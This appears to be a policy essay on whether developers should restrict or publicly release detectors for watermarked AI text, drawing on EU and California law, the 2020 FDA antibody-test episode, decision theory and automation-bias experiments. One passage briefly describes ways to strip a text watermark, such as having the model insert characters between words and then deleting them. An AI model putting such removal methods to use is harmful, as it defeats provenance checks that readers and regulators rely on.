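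In return for this weakness, OpenAI's textGrain lets ChatGPT answer the same question in different ways. Sander and colleagues compared watermarks that allowed equal variety in the answers, using a small open model and a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. They detected textGrain in 89% of unedited 200-token answers, the same as Google's SynthID for text and slightly less than the 91% for their own new method. Since they were promoting a competitor, their result for textGrain is fairly convincing.

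They also found that detection depends on how a company runs its model. Many companies speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them. With a standard version of this, detection of textGrain fell to 67%. OpenAI's own recipe raised it to 84% but slowed the model slightly. An outsider who knows only the watermarking method therefore can't work out how often OpenAI's detector misses text from ChatGPT.

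### Why the stronger detector is the restricted one

Judged by error rates alone, OpenAI restricted the wrong detector, and it could make textGrain's flags even more reliable. With a cut-off that only 0.1% of unmarked passages exceed, textGrain would still catch roughly half of the 200-token psychology passages, and about 98% of its flags would be right at the same base rate. Whole essays should be easier to detect. A 1,500-word essay has about 2,000 tokens, and if the signal keeps adding up as it does between 200 and 400 tokens, OpenAI could set the false positive rate at one in a million and still catch nearly every unedited psychology essay, though it would miss many mathematical ones.

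OpenAI is more cautious than it was in 2023, and the reason seems to be that its view of the people who would use the results has changed. The errors it mentions are real, but they don't explain the added caution. OpenAI described text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations" and added that views about their responsible uses "are still developing". By then it had withdrawn one public detector and told teachers that, in its experience, detectors do not work.

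A more accurate detector can also do more harm when someone misreads it. A teacher who knew the 2023 error rates had good reason to ignore a "likely" label. But "OpenAI watermark detected" sounds like confirmation from the company that made the text, and a teacher might stop looking for other evidence. If so, the 10% of flags that are wrong could do more harm than a larger share of wrong flags from a tool nobody trusted.

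OpenAI may also have had less public-spirited motives. Its 2023 classifier looked for text from many companies' models, but the textGrain detector can expose only OpenAI's own customers. OpenAI may therefore have feared losing customers, which Aaronson says is why it decided against an earlier text watermark. ACS's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* repeats a different explanation, that OpenAI held the earlier watermark back because people could get around it. Both concerns would count against a public detector, which would make the watermark matter more to customers and let anyone check whether their rewording had removed it.

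There are precedents for using restricted release as a trial before public release. OpenAI wrote that its public image checker drew on what it learned from a 2024 research preview of an image classifier. Google limited its SynthID Detector website to approved users from May 2025 to October 2026, before opening it to the public. However, both cases involved only media in which a watermark survives editing better than it does in text.

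### Who may check Claude's watermark

Anthropic also restricts its text detector, but it admits a wider range of users and gives a different reason. Claude's watermark is a version of Google's SynthID for text. When Anthropic explained the method on 14 August 2026, it promised that a detection service would follow soon. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the service is now in private preview, and organisations can request access through a form.

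Anthropic lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups as eligible to use its detector. Selected businesses can also use it if they need to check marks on their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic says it chose these groups in line with its commitments under the EU's code of practice and plans to expand access over time. It does not cite the risk of false positives as a reason for the restriction.

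The research institutions that OpenAI invites can use its detector without judging anyone, but Anthropic's list includes police forces and universities, which may want to know whether a particular person used Claude. Restricted release was supposed to keep the tool from people who would act on its result alone, and Anthropic's list includes some of those with the most power to do so.

Anthropic warns approved users that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" and that the absence of one does not show that people wrote the text. But neither its August article nor its help page gives an error rate, so these users have to interpret results without public figures comparable to the detection rates OpenAI has published for a tool that few people can use.

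Like OpenAI, Anthropic treats files differently from text. Its free public page, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, checks files for Claude's Content Credentials but does not check text. The check runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves their device.

### Objections to choosing the users

Restricted release may leave an accused person unable to check the evidence. This could already happen with Anthropic's detector, because a university can apply for access and run a student's essay through it, but the student cannot apply herself. It is mostly a future problem with OpenAI's detector, because a university's disciplinary office has no obvious way to get access either.

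Letting her test her earlier essays would help against a detector based on style, since it would show whether the detector tends to flag her writing. It would help little against a watermark detector, because a false flag then depends by chance on the exact words in one passage. Ten earlier essays that she wrote honestly would probably all pass even if the flag was wrong.

A better check would divide the disputed essay into passages and test each one. At OpenAI's 1% false-positive rate, an unmarked essay of ten 200-token passages would get three or more flags about once in 9,000 cases. An unedited ChatGPT essay on psychology would get about eight flags. A university could run this test at the student's request and show her the results, but only if the developer's terms allowed it and the university knew the error rates.

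Restriction also lets the developer choose who examines its work. *Text Watermarking* (2026), a sceptical blog post, says that companies will generally offer a way to check a text, "Or not, if they decide you're not entitled to do that". A researcher who needs a company's permission may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it. Hof's concern about the number of separate detectors applies here too, because a fact-checker who wants to test a suspicious article against every major model would need approval from each company.

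Outsiders have examined textGrain anyway. Within weeks of OpenAI's technical report, Sander and colleagues had compared textGrain with competing watermarks, and Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee had proved that it was harder to detect than some of them. They needed only the description of the method. Other researchers have tested watermarks just by sending requests to a watermarked model. But outsiders still can't measure how often OpenAI's own detector wrongly flags text, which is the figure an accused person most needs.

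Approval does not guarantee good judgement. A newspaper or a police force can qualify because of the kind of organisation it is, even if the employee using the tool does not understand base rates. Even a correct detection is easy to misread. CREATe, a research centre for copyright law, warns that this kind of watermark will "not only over-include but also under-include", catching some texts it should not and missing others it should.

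Translation is probably the worst case. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the result carries a full watermark. When Claude only corrects someone's grammar, the watermark can attach to just a few words and may be too faint to detect, according to Anthropic. If a student writes an essay in Romanian and has Claude translate it into English, the translation could get a strong and technically correct flag even though the ideas and arguments are entirely her own. The watermark could therefore still expose many non-native writers to suspicion, although it does not share the older detectors' bias against their English.

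OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only for users in the EU. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. The United Nations University notes that EU law does not require Anthropic to mark text written for a user in Singapore. But the civil society groups on Anthropic's list are those in the EU, so texts by writers in Singapore may carry a mark that a local group has no right to check.

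Sander and colleagues describe a way to give the public partial access. Their watermark combines two keys, and the company can publish one. Anyone could then run a weaker test on their own computer, without permission and without uploading the text. Because the public key accounts for only part of the signal, this test would need roughly twice as much text to be as sensitive as the full one. The company would keep the other key for the full-strength test, which would also detect watermarks forged with the public key.

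For student essays, a public test of this kind could be strict enough to make false flags very rare and still catch most long, unedited AI texts. Cheats could use it too, but an accused student could at least check part of the evidence herself.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect them as AI-generated. Providers with systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply, under an amendment that Ball describes. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

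The article does not state who must be able to run the detector, and it sets no maximum error rate. Verfassungsblog quotes it as requiring providers' methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". If no known method survives heavy rewording, a company whose watermark disappears when people reword the text can argue that a better result was not feasible.

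Article 50(5) complicates the case for restricted access. It requires that people be given the information covered by the article clearly, and no later than their first exposure to the content. Lawyers could dispute whether this rule covers a mark that only software can read. In a May study of methods for marking text, the European Commission (2026) drew on both paragraphs and listed accessibility as one of five requirements, defining it as how easily people can verify a mark and "correctly interpret its responses".

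Supporters of public and restricted release can both cite that definition. Most people cannot verify a mark without access to the detector, but a public detector that many people misread would not meet the definition either.

The Act exempts some AI assistance from marking. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission's guidelines of 20 July include translation, grammar correction and spellchecking among the exempt uses. Anthropic marks translations anyway, so an approved user who finds a watermark cannot conclude that the law required it, or that the writer did anything the law was meant to reveal.

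More detailed duties come from the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the Commission published in June 2026. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and nearly 190 others have signed. The Code calls for more than one kind of mark on other content but accepts a single layer of watermarking for plain text, which cannot carry an attached record. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) welcomed the Code and asked for it to remain "flexible enough to reflect the limitations of current techniques".

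Anthropic's description implies that the Code lets a company start by giving access to certain groups, such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, reads the Code's Commitment 2 as eventually requiring companies to offer free checking to every EU citizen. The two accounts are compatible if the Code allows access to widen in stages. Anthropic's plan to expand its preview fits that reading.

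Restricted access therefore probably satisfies the wording of Article 50(2), and for now it seems to satisfy the Code too, if the right groups have access. OpenAI's position looks weaker than Anthropic's on this point, because its programme mainly admits people who study detection. If the Code entitles fact-checkers and schools to access, that programme is too narrow unless OpenAI interprets "expert organisations" broadly. And if Goedecke is right about Commitment 2, a signatory can restrict access only temporarily.

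### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act goes further on access but doesn't cover text. It took effect in August 2026 and applies to generative AI systems available in the state with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free, public tool that lets people check whether the provider's system created or altered an image, a video or an audio recording. The tool must also have an interface that other software can use. Providers that break the law face a penalty of $5,000 a day for each violation.

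The duty to offer detection tools does not cover text, so OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict their text detectors without breaking it. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* tested thirteen companies' tools but left out Anthropic because it does not generate photorealistic images or videos.

The California law may also explain part of the pattern in what OpenAI has released. The law requires a public checker for images and audio but not for text, and OpenAI's public checker has the same scope. OpenAI added audio files and a software interface to the checker on 31 July, two days before the law took effect. It presented the change as a way to make content easier to verify and did not mention California.

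The law sets no minimum accuracy and does not require companies to publish false positive or false negative rates. It does require them to collect feedback on how well the tool works, and to use relevant feedback when they try to improve it. OpenAI likewise released its 2023 classifier to collect feedback. But users cannot report a wrong result if they never learn where a picture really came from, so the feedback will tend to miss the most convincing errors.

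Under California law, a large provider may limit access to its detection tool where there is a demonstrable risk to the security or integrity of its AI system. It could, for example, block someone who sends thousands of queries to learn how to strip a watermark. The exception does not cover OpenAI's reason for restricting its text detector, which was the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The provider must therefore give the public a detector for images, video and audio even if its own tests show that the detector often fails.

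## The case for withholding a tool until it meets a standard

People who would withhold an unreliable tool oppose a duty like California's because they think a developer should show that a tool is good enough for the people it will judge before releasing it. A student doesn't choose the detector her university uses, and a job applicant may never learn that an employer ran her cover letter through one. If the detector is wrong, the student or applicant suffers for it, while the developer and the employer usually don't.

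The philosopher Silk (2024), in *A New Kind of Risk?*, compares AI developers to carmakers, which we expect to look for dangerous flaws before they sell a car. Silk relies on what philosophers of science call inductive risk. Because a conclusion based on incomplete evidence may be wrong, we should ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. If a test for hazardous chemicals were right only 80% of the time, we would probably want more evidence before we trusted its result.

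Spelled out, the argument for withholding has five premises:

1. False flags do serious harm to people who never agreed to the tool's use.
2. Exposing people to serious harm without their agreement needs a better justification than offering them a risk they can refuse.
3. A developer's warning does not prevent the harm, because the teacher or employer who sees the flag can ignore it.
4. Withdrawing the tool later does not undo the harm, because users have come to expect such results and can get them elsewhere.
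5. Waiting for a better tool does less harm than releasing this one.

The premise about consent is a moral one. Evidence could refute the others, although weighing waiting against release also requires deciding how much a false accusation matters compared with an undetected fraud.

OpenAI's 2023 classifier supports some of these premises better than others. OpenAI told teachers not to rely mainly on the classifier's flags, but a teacher who did rely on them faced no penalty, and her student could not make her follow OpenAI's advice. When OpenAI withdrew the classifier, teachers could switch to other companies' detectors. But schools had wanted a detector before OpenAI offered one, so its release may not have created the habit of relying on detectors.

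### The text watermark OpenAI held back in 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI invited research laboratories and journalism nonprofits to test a detector for images from its generator DALL·E 3. In OpenAI's own tests, the detector recognised about 98% of those images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that AI had not made. It also flagged 5–10% of images from other companies' generators. In August OpenAI updated its post about the detector, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), to discuss a text watermark it had developed but not released. OpenAI called the watermark "highly accurate" and gave three reasons for caution.

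One of OpenAI's concerns was scale. It wrote that even a low false positive rate would produce many wrongly flagged texts if people checked enough of them. Suppose universities checked 65 million essays, as many as Turnitin reported for three months of 2023, and 10% carried the watermark. A false positive rate of 0.1% would then flag about 58,500 honest essays. Yet about 99% of all flags would be correct, provided the detector found nearly every watermark. An objection to the total alone would apply to almost every test that people use on this scale, including very good ones. The total matters most if the students who wrote the wrongly flagged essays have no way to clear themselves.

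OpenAI also said the watermark was easy to remove. It survived paraphrasing, but not translation or rewording by another AI model. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then delete the characters. If the watermark scores each word by the words before it, this scrambles the scores. Ease of removal is a weak reason by itself to withhold the tool, since missing a watermark doesn't lead to a false accusation. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* pointed out that the method would still catch naive cheats.

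The remaining worry was that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. No accuracy standard can remove this harm, because it comes from what readers believe about AI use.

The Wall Street Journal reported other motives the same month. OpenAI had debated the watermarking project for about two years and could have released the tool a year earlier, according to the excerpt in OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. In a company survey of loyal ChatGPT users, nearly a third said the technology would put them off. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Develops Technology Detecting 99% of Plagiarism in ChatGPT Writings* adds that 69% of respondents expected it to lead to false accusations. Internal documents described the watermark as "99.9% effective", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*,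 and tests had found no loss in the quality of ChatGPT's writing.

Fear of false accusations can be both a moral and a commercial reason to withhold a tool, and outsiders can't tell which one was decisive. This is a problem for withholding tools until they meet a standard if the developer alone judges when they are ready. OpenAI never announced an error rate at which it would release the watermark. It began marking text in the EU in 2026, after the law changed, even though editing could still hide the mark and the difficulties it had described in 2024 remained.

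### Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion recognition

Microsoft's Azure Face service let other companies' software analyse photographs of faces, and one feature was supposed to infer a person's emotions. In June 2022 Microsoft (2022) announced that it would retire the feature, on the principle that an AI system should be appropriate for the problem it is meant to solve. Access closed to new customers on 21 June, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it.

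Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* explains why the company retired the feature that guessed emotions from faces. Experts do not agree on what "emotions" are, and the link between a facial expression and a feeling does not hold across regions, groups of people and uses. Microsoft also cited privacy and the risk that customers would use the results to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. It also retired the features that guessed gender and age, and several others.

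These reasons are more fundamental than a high error rate. A tester can count a text detector's mistakes by running it on sentences known to be written by a person or by an AI. But if experts disagree about what counts as anger, a tester has no agreed answers to compare with the tool's. Microsoft could not have waited for the feature to reach 95% accuracy, because there was no agreed way to measure that.

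Microsoft set different rules for different parts of the service. Anyone could still use software that only finds a face in a picture, but customers who wanted to identify people had to apply and describe their intended use. Microsoft kept the retired features for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. A blind user chooses the app and can check what it tells her by asking her friend whether he is smiling, which a job applicant in a recorded interview can't do. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* cautioned that the retirement applied only to open access through Azure Face, and that Microsoft had promised only careful analysis of other systems that infer emotions.

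### The antibody tests of 2020

The closest thing to an experiment on early release comes from medicine. On 16 March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests without its review. In a public health emergency, the FDA normally reviews such tests before they are sold, though it requires less evidence than for full approval. Antibody tests look in the blood for the immune response to an earlier infection, and they cannot reliably show whether someone has the virus now.

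The FDA did require companies to validate their tests and notify the agency. Test reports had to state that the FDA had not reviewed the test and that a result could not diagnose or rule out infection. Only laboratories certified for highly complex work could use the tests. The policy therefore included both the warnings that supporters of public release rely on and the limit to expert users that supporters of restricted release prefer.

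Shah and Shuren's *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* (2020) explains that the FDA was lenient because it wanted early answers about how far the virus had spread and whether antibodies protected people. The agency also wanted to keep its reviewers free for tests of current infection, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022).

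By the end of April, companies were marketing 164 antibody tests under the policy, but at the start of May the FDA had reviewed and authorised only 12. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) describes sellers who had previously marketed scar lotion or "male enhancement powder". Some falsely claimed FDA approval, and the FDA made unreviewed tests look legitimate to buyers by listing them on its website.

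People also used the tests for purposes the warnings ruled out. In late March, 113 members of Congress urged the government to deploy antibody tests quickly and said citizens could use them to prove "their immunity", though nobody yet knew whether antibodies gave any. *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) reports that the Trump administration promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy and made insurers pay for them, even for uses outside the FDA's limits. The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they would diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, which would mean false positives for 3% of people without antibodies. West and colleagues give the real specificity as close to 20%, which would mean false positives for about 80% of them.

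In April 2020 the FDA and other agencies arranged for the National Cancer Institute to check antibody tests against 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without. On 4 May, seven weeks after its lenient policy began, the FDA reversed it. The agency gave manufacturers ten business days to apply for authorisation and required tests to correctly identify at least 90% of samples with antibodies and at least 95% of those without. By early 2021 it had found inadequate performance data in two-thirds of the applications for tests that the institute evaluated.

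The FDA had removed 167 tests from its list by November 2020, 225 by February 2021 and 268 by July 2021. Some were removed because their makers never applied for authorisation, so not all were proven failures. The clean-up was slow. One test stayed on the list for 359 days before the FDA refused to authorise it, according to *COVID-19* (2022), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. West and colleagues wrote in May 2021 that the FDA had told doctors to stop using the bad tests but had not recalled them, and that some were still in use.

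Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for such tests, called the March policy "flawed" in the New England Journal of Medicine in February 2021 (excerpted in Precision Vaccinations, *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests*, 2021). They wrote that, knowing what they had since learned, they would not have allowed sales without review, "even within the limits we initially imposed".

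That is strong support for the premises about warnings and withdrawal, and it comes from people who had reason to defend the policy. It is less clear how much harm the tests did. GAO found that the FDA did not track how many COVID-19 tests companies distributed or how many were in use, so nobody can count the people who wrongly believed they had antibodies. Shuren and Stenzel also acknowledged that other pressures may have helped flood the market.

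The comparison with OpenAI is also limited because OpenAI published an unflattering error rate in 2023, whereas some antibody companies advertised false ones. A supporter of public release could say that the FDA should have required honest labels instead of imposing a ban. But someone would have had to check the labels first, which takes much of the same work as a review.

### What the standard would be, and who would set it

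A simple standard like the FDA's leaves out important information, such as how common past infection is among the people tested. Suppose 5% of 1,000 people have had COVID-19, and a test just meets the required 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It will correctly identify 45 people and wrongly flag about 48 others, so a positive result will be right slightly less than half the time. Shah and Shuren warned of this on the day they announced the new policy, and said that some people might need a second test.

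Small samples also make a standard easier to pass by luck. The FDA asked for at least 75 samples without antibodies. With 75, a test could wrongly flag at most three and still reach 95%. A test with a true false-positive rate of 10% would pass about one time in 20, and one with a rate of exactly 5% would fail about half the time. West and colleagues wanted at least 100 samples of each kind, and ideally hundreds when few people have had the disease.

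The FDA had the authority to set a threshold and a laboratory to check it, but text watermarks have neither an agreed test nor an accredited auditor, as Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). They tested the open version of Google's SynthID text watermark on two models and detected it in 39% of 200-token passages, with false positives set at 1%. Sander and colleagues reported 89% for the same watermark at a stricter false positive rate. The teams' set-ups differed, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average score rather than the trained detector that Google also distributes. If the standard were 80% detection, the watermark would pass one team's test and fail the other's.

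Silk's principle implies that the standard should also depend on what follows a flag. Let B be the benefit of acting on a correct flag and H the harm of acting on a false one. Acting on flags does more good than harm only if

likelihood ratio > (H / B) × (odds against the property before the test)

If one essay in ten is AI-written, those odds are 9 to 1. The table applies the formula to three uses, with invented values for H / B.

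| What follows a flag | Base rate | H / B | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university charges the student with misconduct | 10% | 20 | 180 |
| A teacher asks to see earlier drafts | 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| A chatbot refuses a request | 0.1% | 0.02 | 20 |

OpenAI's 2023 classifier had a ratio of 2.9, which was too weak for any of these. The company's 2026 watermark detector has a ratio of about 80 for unedited 200-token psychology passages, which would justify asking for drafts but not a misconduct charge. The chatbot filter in the earlier example has a ratio of 45 (0.90 / 0.02), so it passes easily.

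A developer can't choose how people use a publicly released tool. If anyone may use it, some university will use it to bring charges, however clearly the developer recommends asking students for drafts instead. A cautious developer would therefore base its standard for public release on the most harmful use it can realistically expect, and accept a lower standard for users whose purposes it can control.

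### What waiting costs

Withholding a tool can also hurt people. In February 2020, American laboratories were authorised to use only one COVID-19 test, which came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Contamination during manufacture made it unusable in many public laboratories. On 21 February, the Food and Drug Administration learned that only seven public laboratories were using it. For most of that month, the country could test very few people while the virus spread.

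On 29 February the FDA began letting qualified laboratories use their own diagnostic tests before applying for authorisation. By 11 May, 245 laboratories had told the FDA they would do so. The FDA later found design or validation problems in 82 of 125 applications. Even so, laboratory and manufacturer groups told GAO that the leniency had been instrumental in expanding testing, and two said the earlier requirement for review may have held testing back. These groups represent companies and laboratories that wanted to offer tests, but the February shortage supports their account. Requiring review had also left the country dependent on a single test, the CDC's, which passed the FDA's review and then failed.

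Shuren and Stenzel's regret concerned antibody tests, which were less useful than diagnostic tests even when their results were correct. A correct diagnosis let an infected person isolate at once, but people could safely do little with a correct antibody result in 2020 because nobody knew how well antibodies protected them. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest when even a correct result would be of little use.

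Delay also complicates the argument from consent, because people who caught the virus from undiagnosed carriers had not agreed to wait for better tests. A supporter of withholding can reply that a developer is more responsible for a false accusation its tool produces than for a fraud it fails to catch. Philosophers dispute that distinction. Even if it holds, it does little to defend a regulator that forbids laboratories to use their tests, because the regulator is actively preventing them from helping.

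Weak tests can be useful when a second check follows. In the example of 1,000 people, giving everyone who tested positive a second antibody test of the same quality would leave about 41 correct positives and two or three false ones, so a repeated positive would be right about 94% of the time. However, some people with antibodies would test negative the second time. Doctors already diagnose HIV with a sequence of tests.

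The calculation assumes that the two tests err independently. Two AI-text detectors trained on similar writing may both wrongly flag a student whose prose is unusually formulaic, and the second result will make the teacher more confident while adding little evidence. Earlier drafts or a conversation about the essay would be a better check, if the teacher asks for them.

GAO recommended that the FDA decide in advance when it would start allowing unreviewed tests in an emergency and when it would stop. The FDA had let some unreviewed tests stay available for more than a year, even after authorising hundreds of others. An AI developer could likewise announce, when it releases an unreliable tool, a date by which it will withdraw the tool unless an outside laboratory has confirmed a stated error rate.

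## Whether people discount a tool they are warned about

People who would release an unreliable safety tool assume that users will heed warnings about it, while those who would withhold it assume they won't. If users gave each result the weight it deserved, a developer could release even a very weak tool with its error rates, and at worst people would ignore it.

### What an ideal user would do with a weak detector

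The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a rational person deciding alone never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before she acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Suppose a test has several possible results e, and the person can choose among several actions A. If she acts without looking, she has to pick one action for all the results, and the best she can expect is

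max over A of [ Σ P(e) × value of A given e ]

If she looks first, she can pick the best action for each result:

Σ P(e) × [ max over A of value of A given e ]

The second quantity can't be smaller, because she can always ignore the result and do what she would have done without it. The two are equal when no result would change her decision. In 1951, David Blackwell had proved the related theorem that a more informative test is at least as good for every such decision-maker, whatever she values. Any test is at least as informative as no test, so even OpenAI's 2023 classifier could not make an ideal user worse off.

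Philosophers disagree about how general this is. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as he stated it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the traditional reply, which is that learning itself has a hidden downside in every supposed exception. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that looking is rational only as a way to make your action depend on the answer to a question. A teacher can apply this test by asking whether she would act differently if the detector gave a different result.

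The 2023 classifier's result usually shouldn't change whether a teacher accuses a student. If a wrongful accusation is nine times as bad as a missed case of cheating, she should accuse a student only if she is more than 90% sure, which is odds of 9 to 1. A flag multiplies her odds by 2.9, so it raises them past 9 to 1 only if they started above about 3.1 to 1, or 76%. A clean result multiplies them by 0.81, so it brings them below 9 to 1 only if they started under about 11 to 1, or 92%. The result should therefore change her decision only if she was between about 76% and 92% sure before she saw it.

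The gain is modest even inside that range. If the teacher has good reason to think each of 1,000 students is 85% likely to have cheated, accusing those the classifier flags would catch 221 of the 850 cheats and wrongly accuse about 13 honest students. If each wrongful accusation is as bad as missing nine cheats, the net benefit is equivalent to catching about 100 cheats. If only 10% of the students had cheated, accusing everyone flagged would catch 26 cheats but do as much harm as missing 729, so an ideal user would not act on the flags.

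The range depends on what the teacher is deciding and how good the detector is. The table compares the classifier with textGrain, OpenAI's 2026 watermark, on unedited 200-token psychology passages. For textGrain, the starting belief is the chance that the text carries the watermark.

| Decision | Harm of acting wrongly, if the benefit of acting rightly is 1 | Act if more than | 2023 classifier can change the decision from | textGrain can change it from |
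|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse the student | 9 | 90% sure | 76% to 92% | 10% to 98% |
| Accuse, if both mistakes count equally | 1 | 50% sure | 26% to 55% | 1% to 83% |
| Ask to see earlier drafts | 0.5 | 33% sure | 15% to 38% | 0.6% to 71% |

The middle row shows how a tool can do harm even when its user reasons perfectly. Good's theorem measures benefit only by what the decision-maker cares about. If a teacher thinks a wrongful accusation is no worse than a missed case, and starts 30% sure that each of 1,000 students cheated, she should accuse everyone who is flagged. She will catch 78 cheats and wrongly accuse 63 honest students. The detector has helped slightly by her standard, but by the nine-to-one standard it has done a great deal of harm, all of it to people other than her.

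The theorem also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour because the user looks at the result. If students know about the detector, cheats may reword their essays and honest students may write awkwardly to avoid being flagged. Apart from such reactions and harm to other people, a free result can do harm only if the user gives it the wrong weight.

### The flight simulator experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated result over other evidence, or to stop looking when the machine reports nothing. Following a wrong prompt is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it is an error of omission.

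In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka writes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that the researchers told these students that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the other instruments were always accurate.

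The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported that students who had the aid missed 41% of those six, while students without it missed 3%. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction, even though the instruments on the same screen showed the error. Students obeyed about 65% of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students obeyed all six.

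The students had taken in the warning. On average they guessed that the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it when it was plainly wrong. Students who estimated more wrong instructions did follow fewer of them, but this may only mean that students who checked the instruments noticed more of the mistakes.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An airline that looked only at these totals would keep the aid, and that would probably be the right decision.

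Professional pilots behaved much the same way. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the display falsely announced an engine fire. The pilots had heard beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

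In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They attributed the bias largely to attention, arguing that people with several things to do stop checking whatever the machine normally handles.

A teacher using a detector is in a different position from these students and pilots. The flight aid was right 94% of the time, and anyone could check it by glancing at a gauge. The 2023 classifier was far less accurate, and a teacher has no comparable way to check who wrote an essay. She should be more sceptical of the classifier because it is weaker, but she may be less sceptical because its results are hard to check.

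### Experiments with AI advice

Studies of AI support the second possibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These results don't show how the radiologists would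 have done without suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included this comparison, and wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below its level without AI.

Teachers also seem to defer to AI when it is too harsh. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports an experiment in which 1,300 teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong grade. Some were told the grade came from AI and others that it came from another teacher. They were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if they thought it came from AI, and the researchers' measure of unfairness was 22% larger in that case. Wrongly flagging an essay is also an unfairly harsh judgement by a machine, so this result is worrying for students.

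*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a teacher's decision to accuse. In it, 2,040 people judged whether a stranger's account of weekend plans was true. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Some judges worked alone, some automatically saw a lie-detection algorithm's verdict, and some could buy the verdict for five pence. The algorithm caught 81% of lies but also flagged 47% of true statements, so its flags had a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, lower than the 2023 classifier's.

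Judges accused 19% of the writers without the algorithm and 30% when every judge saw its verdict. The next table converts the published rates into correct and wrong accusations.

| What judges could see | Correct accusations per 100 statements | Wrong accusations per 100 statements |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Its verdict, shown to everyone | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Its verdict, if they paid for it | 16.3 | 15.5 |

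Showing the algorithm's verdict to everyone more than doubled correct accusations and hardly changed the number of wrong ones, because only 40% of judges who saw a "lie" verdict accused the writer. When judges had to ask for the verdict, about a third did, and 85% of those who received a "lie" verdict made the accusation. Under this arrangement, wrong accusations rose by about a third compared with no algorithm, although with 510 judges in each group, some of that increase could be chance.

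This matters for public release because people who visit a detector's website have chosen to ask for its verdict. The judges who asked for one weren't clearly more inclined to accuse people to begin with. In another group, von Schenk and colleagues withheld the verdict from judges who had asked for it. Those judges accused 28% of writers, while judges in the group who hadn't asked accused 21%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Being told "lie" after asking seems to have led judges to accuse more often.

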